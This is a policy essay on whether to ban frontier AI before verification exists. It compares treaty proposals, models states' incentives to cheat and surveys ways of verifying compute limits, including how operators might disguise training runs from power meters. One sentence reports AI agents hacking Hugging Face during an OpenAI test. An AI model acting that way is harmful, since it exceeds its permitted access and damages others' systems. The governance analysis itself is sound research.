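Campaigners, researchers and a few legislators now want governments to prohibit the most dangerous forms of AI, and they face the same choice the TPNW's negotiators did. Under a *ban-first approach*, governments would agree to a binding prohibition and decide later how to verify compliance. Under a *verification-first approach*, they would not accept a binding prohibition until they had agreed on how to verify it.

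Some of the proposals would ban *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Others would ban only *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so banning it would not require any state to destroy an arsenal, but it would require many AI companies to give up a goal they have announced.

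### What each proposal would ban, and when

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter of September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. One of its organisers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, argued that countries unable to agree on what they want from AI must at least agree on what it must never do, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). The letter called for an independent body to implement the agreement but did not propose any particular red lines, according to Wikipedia's article *Global call for AI red lines*. It thus required verification in principle but left governments to choose the prohibitions and the checks. With less than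 four weeks of 2026 left, no such agreement was in sight.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published a month later, calls in a single sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The full wording, given in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, does not define superintelligence, name an enforcer or mention verification. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. It resembles the short ban that most states favoured in 2016, although it is a public appeal and not a legal text.

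Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) took the opposite course in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a complete draft treaty and a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and believe that superintelligence built with today's methods could wipe out humanity.

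Their draft measures the training of an AI model in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Parties would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The parties would also restrict research into better training methods, since capabilities could otherwise keep improving under the cap.

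Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would then move these clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. Smaller clusters could stay outside. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate, they would take nearly two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

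A new technical body would run the system under a council on which the United States and China each had a veto. The draft leaves much to later annexes, including a precise definition of an AI chip. Scher and colleagues compare this with the NPT, whose members settled the details of inspections with the IAEA after signing. The comparison is fair, because their draft also names an inspector and sets a deadline. One weakness in the draft is that the council must approve short-notice "challenge" inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering.

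The draft AI treaty has stricter withdrawal terms than the TPNW. Both require twelve months' notice, but a state leaving the AI treaty would also have to disable its large chip clusters or move them abroad, whereas the TPNW lets a departing state keep its old weapons material.

The newest proposed bans come from legislators. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence outright in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. The government would then seek agreements with other countries. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported the bill's launch on 23 September. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes a similar effort in Britain.

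The American bill defines superintelligence to include any AI that can match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies and the new agency could argue for years about whether existing models qualify. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by treating any unauthorised work above their limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

Governments acting together have been more cautious. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president's office published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026; Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in a joint declaration in Paris to test the most powerful models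 for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). They also praised AI as a source of economic and scientific progress (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What it leaves for later | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Whatever red lines governments choose | The red lines and the method of checking them | Ban and verification together |
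| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Definition, enforcement and verification | Ban first |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and related research | Technical annexes | Verification in the treaty |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development for a time | The agency's rules and international agreements | Ban first |
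| Leaders' call and Paris declaration, 2026 | Nothing | Any prohibition | Testing first |

### The case for banning first

Supporters of an early ban worry that treaty talks are too slow. The TPNW's negotiators left out the details of verification and finished in just over three months, while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention took two decades. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, recalls one from that summer, when AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

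National law could also do more against AI companies than against nuclear arsenals. A government that owns warheads is unlikely to prosecute itself, but most leading AI developers are private firms. They need investors, staff, chips and electricity, and courts have power over all of these. Under the American bill, a company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and a person up to 20 years in prison. Few investors would put billions of dollars into a project that risked those penalties, even without foreign inspections. The authorities would still have to find out what companies were doing, but they could use subpoenas, audits and the police.

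This works only if the government wants to enforce the law. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might start building them once they understood the stakes.

Middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, could act without waiting for those two AI leaders. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude AI companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. TPNW members such as Austria and Mexico have no such means of pressure, because nuclear-armed states do not need to sell warheads to them. Some middle powers also control things that AI developers need. The Netherlands, whose government published the September call, is home to ASML, the dominant maker of the machines that print advanced chips. If the Dutch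 stopped exporting those machines, it would have far more effect than signing a treaty.

But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than those they sell. Losing customers in twenty countries would cost these companies money, but it might not stop them from developing such models.

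Delay could also make verification harder. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread, which would make them harder to track. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as prevent others from training new ones. These are good reasons to start early, but they apply to building an inspection system as much as to passing a ban.

### The case for settling verification first

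The other side is mainly afraid of a secret violator. Former nuclear powers could answer a few hidden warheads by rearming, but if a country secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it, its rivals might never catch up. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might give them "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". They doubt that anyone could build one safely today, but a government that believed it could would still have a reason to break the ban.

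On one view, distrust could wreck an unverified ban even if nobody cheated. China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and the United States would assume the same about China. Neither could prove its innocence, so each would have a reason to start a secret programme as insurance.

A ban that only careful developers obeyed could be worse than no ban. Suppose the most careful developer is six months ahead of a reckless one and stops work for two years. The reckless developer would catch up after six months and lead for the next 18. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Their estimates support wide participation and strong enforcement, but the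 argument about recklessness also depends on the developers who stop being more careful than those who continue.

### The American and Chinese positions

A ban without the United States and China would restrain almost none of the leading developers. Aguirre reports that in September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His position rules out the verified treaty as well as the unverified one. The same week, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, asked the Security Council for measures much weaker than a ban: international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

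It is less clear whether China would accept a ban. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, so Beijing does not object in principle to international AI bodies, but such an organisation need not prohibit anything. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

The absence of the United States and China is a problem for every proposal, though critics often cite it against an unverified ban. MIRI's draft treaty contains detailed verification provisions, yet at present it has no better prospect of American support than the one-sentence Statement. As with the nuclear-armed states, the political decision to accept a ban seems to come before verification. Whether the ban or verification should come first would become important if either country wanted a ban but feared that the other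 would cheat.

### Commitments that wait for a condition

A government in that position could ratify a ban now, with its obligations starting only when certain other countries had also ratified or when an inspectorate was ready to work. It would then not risk stopping alone. But the ban might never start. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not.

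The AI proposals use conditions mostly to decide when a ban should end. The Statement would lift it after scientists and the public were satisfied, and the American bill would end the pause on advanced AI once the new agency was working. Scher and colleagues come closer to a conditional start in an appendix on how the United States and China might reach their treaty in stages:

- The two governments issue a joint declaration, track AI chips and begin research on verification.
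- They exchange confidential information on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
- They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
- They put the treaty into effect.

Under this plan, the ban would start only after the two sides had tried out some of the checks. Scher and colleagues present the plan as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

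Outsiders would also need to be able to tell when a condition had been met. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wrote in November 2026 that the company seemed to have crossed it already. But much of the evidence is confidential, so the public cannot check this. If a treaty depended on such a threshold, its parties would need agreed measurements and access to companies' data before the ban began.

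A ban could instead start at once and lapse after a year unless inspectors were at work by then. This would limit how long governments had to trust one another. However, a government that wanted to escape the ban could obstruct the inspectorate until the year was over.

### When cheating pays

A simple model shows why the two sides put such different weight on verification. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

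Suppose a government gains nothing extra by complying with a ban. If it cheats and nobody finds out in time, it gains G. If others catch it in time, they stop the project and it pays a cost P, for example through sanctions. The chance of detection is d. The expected value of cheating is therefore (1 − d)G − dP. Compliance pays when this is less than zero, which means:

d > G/(G + P)

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Cost if caught (P) | Compliance pays if the chance of detection is above |
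|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Inspectors need to catch just over half of all cheats if the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, and more than nine in ten if the gain is nine times the loss. Ordinary intelligence gathering might therefore be enough to sustain an unverified ban on something of modest value, but probably not on something enormously valuable.

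Heavier penalties can make up for weak detection, as the last row shows. MIRI's draft relies partly on heavy penalties, since it would let parties sabotage or even bomb a forbidden project as a last resort. But a government deciding whether to cheat will weigh only the penalties it expects to suffer, and it may not believe that anyone would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state.

Detection also has to come early enough. If the violator had already finished its system and could keep the gain, it would have done better to comply only if d were greater than G/P. With G at 9 and P at 1, that is impossible, because even certain detection would leave the violator 8 ahead.

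Faster AI progress makes it harder to detect a secret project before it finishes. Suppose a project takes four years and other countries have a 30% chance of discovering it each year. The chance that they miss it in all four years is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so they have a 76% chance of finding it. That is just above the 75% needed to deter a government that would gain 3 if it succeeded and lose 1 if caught. If progress were twice as fast and the project took only two years, the chance of finding it would fall to 51%, and the government would gain on average by cheating.

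MIRI's researchers would question whether cheating brings any gain. If a superintelligence killed everyone, the violator would die too, and governments that understood this would comply without inspectors. Scher and colleagues therefore describe the incentives to cheat as illusory. But a government's decision depends on the gain it expects, and a government that thinks it can control a superintelligence will expect a large gain. The model also leaves out the fear that others will cheat, which could keep an honest government from joining.

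### Treaty delays and the pace of AI

Under the nuclear treaties, years passed between promises and inspections. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much AI could improve during such a delay. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

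Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. On one index of capabilities, progress was 1.9 times as fast, equivalent to roughly two years of earlier progress in one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

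The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were also becoming harder to measure, which would be a problem for any ban defined by what a model can do.

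The table converts several treaty delays into years of AI progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. It assumes that METR's estimate for one company applies to the whole field and that the speed-up stays constant.

| Delay | Calendar time | Progress at 1.3 times the earlier pace | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's deadline for declaring chips | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months | 1 year |
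| NPT deadline for a safeguards agreement | 2 years | 2.6 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| TPNW, from adoption to entry into force | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 7 years | 10.5 years |
| TPNW, from adoption to the end of the 2026 conference | 9.4 years | 12 years | 19 years | 28 years |
| Chemical weapons, from the 1972 promise to the 1993 convention | 21 years | 27 years | 42 years | 63 years |

Delay would also make a numerical limit out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three and a half years, the time the TPNW took to enter into force, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 47 (3^3.5). A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that needed about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the negotiators chose the limit. To address this, MIRI's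 draft would let the head of the technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency. The change would last at most 30 days unless the council approved it.

Both sides can cite these figures. If governments wait for a complete inspection system, a company may build the AI before it is banned. If they ban it first and take three years to send inspectors, a violator may have time to build it in secret.

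### Where the two views part

The disagreement is largely about how much a cheater would gain and how long the gain would last. If cheating brought a six-month lead that others could soon make up, an unverified ban would be worth trying, because it could slow law-abiding companies at little risk to anyone. If the lead were permanent, one violation could matter more than years of compliance by everyone else.

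METR's findings partly support the more worried view. If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best models may also improve them fastest, and its lead could grow. But METR studied the speed of progress at one company, not the gap between that company and its rivals. The case for banning first would be stronger if other developers kept catching up within months even as AI took over more of the research, while a widening gap would strengthen the case for waiting.

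The two sides also make different assumptions about how long a ban would go unverified. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have declared sites to visit within about four months. Neither the Statement nor the American bill's promise to seek agreements abroad sets a date. An undated promise is much riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI could advance a long way while the parties were still choosing an inspector.

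People who want verification ready before a ban also need to set a date. Waiting for verification could postpone a ban indefinitely, just as the nuclear-armed states' demand for better security conditions has postponed disarmament. To avoid this, supporters of waiting would have to specify what chance of detecting violations they would accept and start building the means to achieve it.

Whether to ban frontier AI before verification is ready probably depends on the country. A state without a leading AI developer has little to gain from a secret project, so it can ban frontier AI at once and enforce the ban through its own courts and markets. The United States and China have far more to gain from cheating and more to fear from each other. For them, banning first makes sense only if verification follows within months and the treaty names the inspector and the date inspections begin.

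## How far a frontier AI ban could be verified now

Inspectors checking a ban on frontier AI would look for large training runs, concentrations of advanced chips, and research that gets more out of the same *compute*, the processing power that chips supply. Chips are the easiest to find, because only a few companies can make them and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Research is the hardest, because a better training method may be just a few pages of code that its inventor can test on a small cluster. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods adds that it helps to know what the finished models can do.

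*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into smaller tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, that known data centres do no other large-scale work, and that nobody has hidden a data centre. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so close monitoring of declared sites achieves little if inspectors cannot find undeclared ones.

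### Chip production and sales records

Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Buyers are also concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%.

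Records of this kind show how many chips exist and who should have them, but not what the chips are being used for. They are also incomplete for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a more thorough search to account for most of these and leave about a million untraced.

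Even when the owner of AI chips is known, their location may not be. Researchers using public sources had located the buildings that held just 15% of the chips, although they had looked only for the largest sites. Governments could locate more with customs records and company accounts. They would also have to decide what counts as an AI chip, because the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

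### Satellites and electricity use

Outsiders can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program for spotting data centres found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that.

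The table compares what outsiders can see with how fast a cluster could exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, at the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assumed.

| H100 chips | Electricity use | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | Just over a day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 11 days |
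| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 16 weeks |

Satellites would be a poor way to enforce such a low limit, because a cluster that fits in a shipping container could exceed it in four months, and nothing visible from outside would reveal the cluster.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. Inspectors could use the records to list places to visit if electricity companies cooperated.

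These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may detect more than public researchers, but they do not publish their detection rates.

### What outsiders learned about Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye estimated the campus's power capacity without going inside. They bought satellite pictures, identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out how much heat the units could remove. They left out one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers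 for powerful AI servers. They estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones could supply about 286 megawatts to their computers.

The pictures also showed which buildings were running. Coloured blurs on some of the cooling fans meant that the fans were turning, and one tower had what looked like water vapour above it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a record of the site's construction, lists three buildings as operating by August 2026. The dates are approximate. One building did not seem to be fully running on 5 March but was running on 12 May, so it could have started at any time in between.

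Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips in use from estimates of Huawei's sales, because they could not see the chips themselves. They assumed that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. They are 90% confident that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s.

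The central estimate of Horinger's capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range is about 12%. Outsiders can therefore tell that one site is far bigger than another, which would help a government judge how far ahead a rival might be.

Checking a ban requires much more detail. At the speed assumed in the table, 81,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three hours. No satellite picture could show whether the computers spent those hours training a new model or answering customers' questions. Satellites would be more useful if the ban required the whole site to close, because turning fans would then suggest cheating. Even then, a few racks could keep running without producing enough heat for anyone to notice.

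### On-site inspection

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records, and seal machines that are supposed to be off. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design and visiting during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's other tools for the same purpose.

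*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", the method with the strongest precedent in existing treaties. But inspection takes a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a running rack whether it is training a banned model or doing permitted work. They can visit only the sites they know about, and only with the host government's permission.

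### Devices attached to chips

Electricity meters could help detect training between visits, because training makes a building's electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm that answering customers' questions does not produce. The chips use more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and in a large run this cycle repeats about once a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software to find this pattern in readings from a meter on the building's power supply. Inspectors could protect the meter against tampering, so they would not have to trust the operator's chips or staff. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

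Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only one worked, and even its strongest form was detected in at least 87% of cases over a full day. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model this way. The daily test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors watching 1,000 honest data centres would have about one false alarm a day to investigate, which seems manageable.

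The result is promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working data centre with many chips, and other machines with a similar cycle can cause false alarms. Tests on real hardware have so far been done closer to the chip. Kimpson and colleagues report that Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor on a chip's power cables to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% with readings from the chips themselves, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an Nvidia H200 to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

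An electricity meter could also help limit undeclared computing at a known site. Every calculation uses energy, so the electricity a site consumes sets a ceiling on how much computing it has done. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), it is still an open question how low inspectors could set that ceiling.

Other devices would copy a sample of the data chips send each other, so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Tapping every connection between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler device that records only the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. So far it is a schematic design, and it does not address undeclared clusters.

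### Monitoring built into chips

A chip could log the programs it ran and sign the log so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. This would give inspectors the most detailed view of any method. Some chips already have related features for *confidential computing*, which let two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result.

In a trial described in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. Harack thinks existing technology is good enough to check commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

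Baker and colleagues are also wary of monitoring features built into chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security rating. Makers often cannot fix a flaw in a chip after producing it, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would have to trust the monitoring features in American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust those in Huawei's.

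### Checks of training records

An operator can save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors can then pick some of these intervals at random and repeat the training on computers they trust. If the result roughly matches the next saved copy, the record is probably genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to forge records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further checks.

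Because the records contain a company's most valuable secrets, Harack and colleagues propose that the operator commit to them in advance with short cryptographic strings, much as Philippe and colleagues suggested for lists of North Korean nuclear sites. The operator would later reveal the records only inside a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Programs there would check them and report whether the training had followed the rules.

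This is a good way to confirm that a declared run stayed within a limit, but it cannot reveal an undeclared run. Nobody has yet built the neutral data centre.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. They suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and having them meet inspectors regularly in private. Inspectors could also interview staff about a narrow list of subjects and look for contradictions.

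People are probably the best source of evidence on banned research, which may not show up in satellite images or electricity bills. They could also report tampering with meters or chips. But a government could use a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94% with 287 people but only 18% with 20.

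AI may reduce the number of witnesses to a secret project. METR found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, so such a project might need fewer engineers than the reports on older models imply. It would still need people to build and maintain its data centre.

Governments can also check compliance through their own spies and intercepted communications, without the other side's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries without strong intelligence services would have to decide whether to believe what the United States or China told them.

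### How soon the methods could be ready

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training over many small sites. They thought attached devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features built into chips would take several years to design and spread through the world's stock of chips.

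Baker and colleagues reached a similar view after a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They described six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, devices that tap data, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Governments could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

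Work in 2026 has made power meters look more practical but has not produced a complete system. In April, Harack still expected one to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. AI could shorten the engineering, since it now does much of this kind of work, but it would do less to speed up negotiations or the manufacture and installation of possibly millions of sensors.

| Method | When inspectors could use it | Does it need the other side's cooperation? | Main gap |
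|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and national intelligence | First day | No | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Existing chip sales records | First day, but incomplete | Partly | Chips with no known owner |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | At short notice | Yes, to work well | Small, loyal teams |
| On-site inspection | As soon as the host admits trained inspectors | Yes | What running chips are computing |
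| Tracking new chips from the factory | After agreement with a few manufacturers and their governments | Yes, from the countries that make them | Chips sold earlier |
| Power meters and data taps | Several months at the earliest | Yes | Undeclared sites |
| Re-running training records in a neutral data centre | Probably a few years | Yes | Undeclared runs |
| New monitoring features in chips | Several years | Yes, and from chipmakers | Older chips |

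On the first day of a ban, governments could watch the largest sites from outside and look for leaked information. They might notice if a rival kept a site like Colossus 2 running after promising to close it, but they could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP this way.

### What could wait

A ban that began with a shutdown would not need the most sophisticated verification tools at first. An inspector can use seals, cameras and a power meter to confirm that a cluster is off, without knowing anything about the operator's models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other monitoring leaves doubt. Re-running training records and building new features into chips would mainly allow permitted work to continue, so governments could introduce these measures later and let each site restart once it could be checked.

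Closing large data centres until the checks were ready would deprive businesses and researchers of AI services, and their governments would be tempted to reopen the sites early. A ban that allowed these data centres to keep serving customers would need meters and data taps almost from the start.

Chip tracking could not be deferred, because inspectors might never be able to show that they had found all the chips that left the factory before it began. The same problem arises with plutonium that a state made before inspectors arrived. Chips are easier to account for in some ways. They can be counted individually, have serial numbers and do not get lost in waste pipes. They also wear out, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. But the amounts that matter are a much smaller share of the total. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would be 0.0005% of the 20.2 million counted worldwide, while the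 plutonium in ten hidden warheads would be about 0.04% of the American stock.

The number of chips to trace is also growing fast. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would have eight times the capacity after 21 months. Registering chips as they are made and sold is far easier than searching for them afterwards.

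Delay makes a ban harder to verify because the compute needed to train a given model is falling. If it keeps falling to a third each year, as on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, 1,000 hidden H100s could do in three years what takes 27,000 today. A training run that needs 10,000 H100s now, which fill a building that satellites can reliably find, would need only 100 in a little over four years, and those would fit in a shipping container. That would happen before Harack and colleagues' five years of preparation were over.

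A system that governments completed in 2031 might therefore work as designed and still miss the most important projects. Nuclear inspectors have less of this problem because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall by two thirds every year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

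Governments could slow this by restricting research into more efficient training, as MIRI's draft would. Inspectors could look for large experiments as they would for other big computing jobs, but they would have to learn about small ones mostly from people. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar ones spread.

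States can do some of the urgent work without a treaty. Harack and colleagues recommend that states start tracking AI chips and the machines that make them on their own, and combine their efforts later. A government could also require companies to keep their training records and protect employees who report violations. If a ban followed, inspectors would have a list of chips and a set of training records to work from, even if the neutral data centre was still years away.
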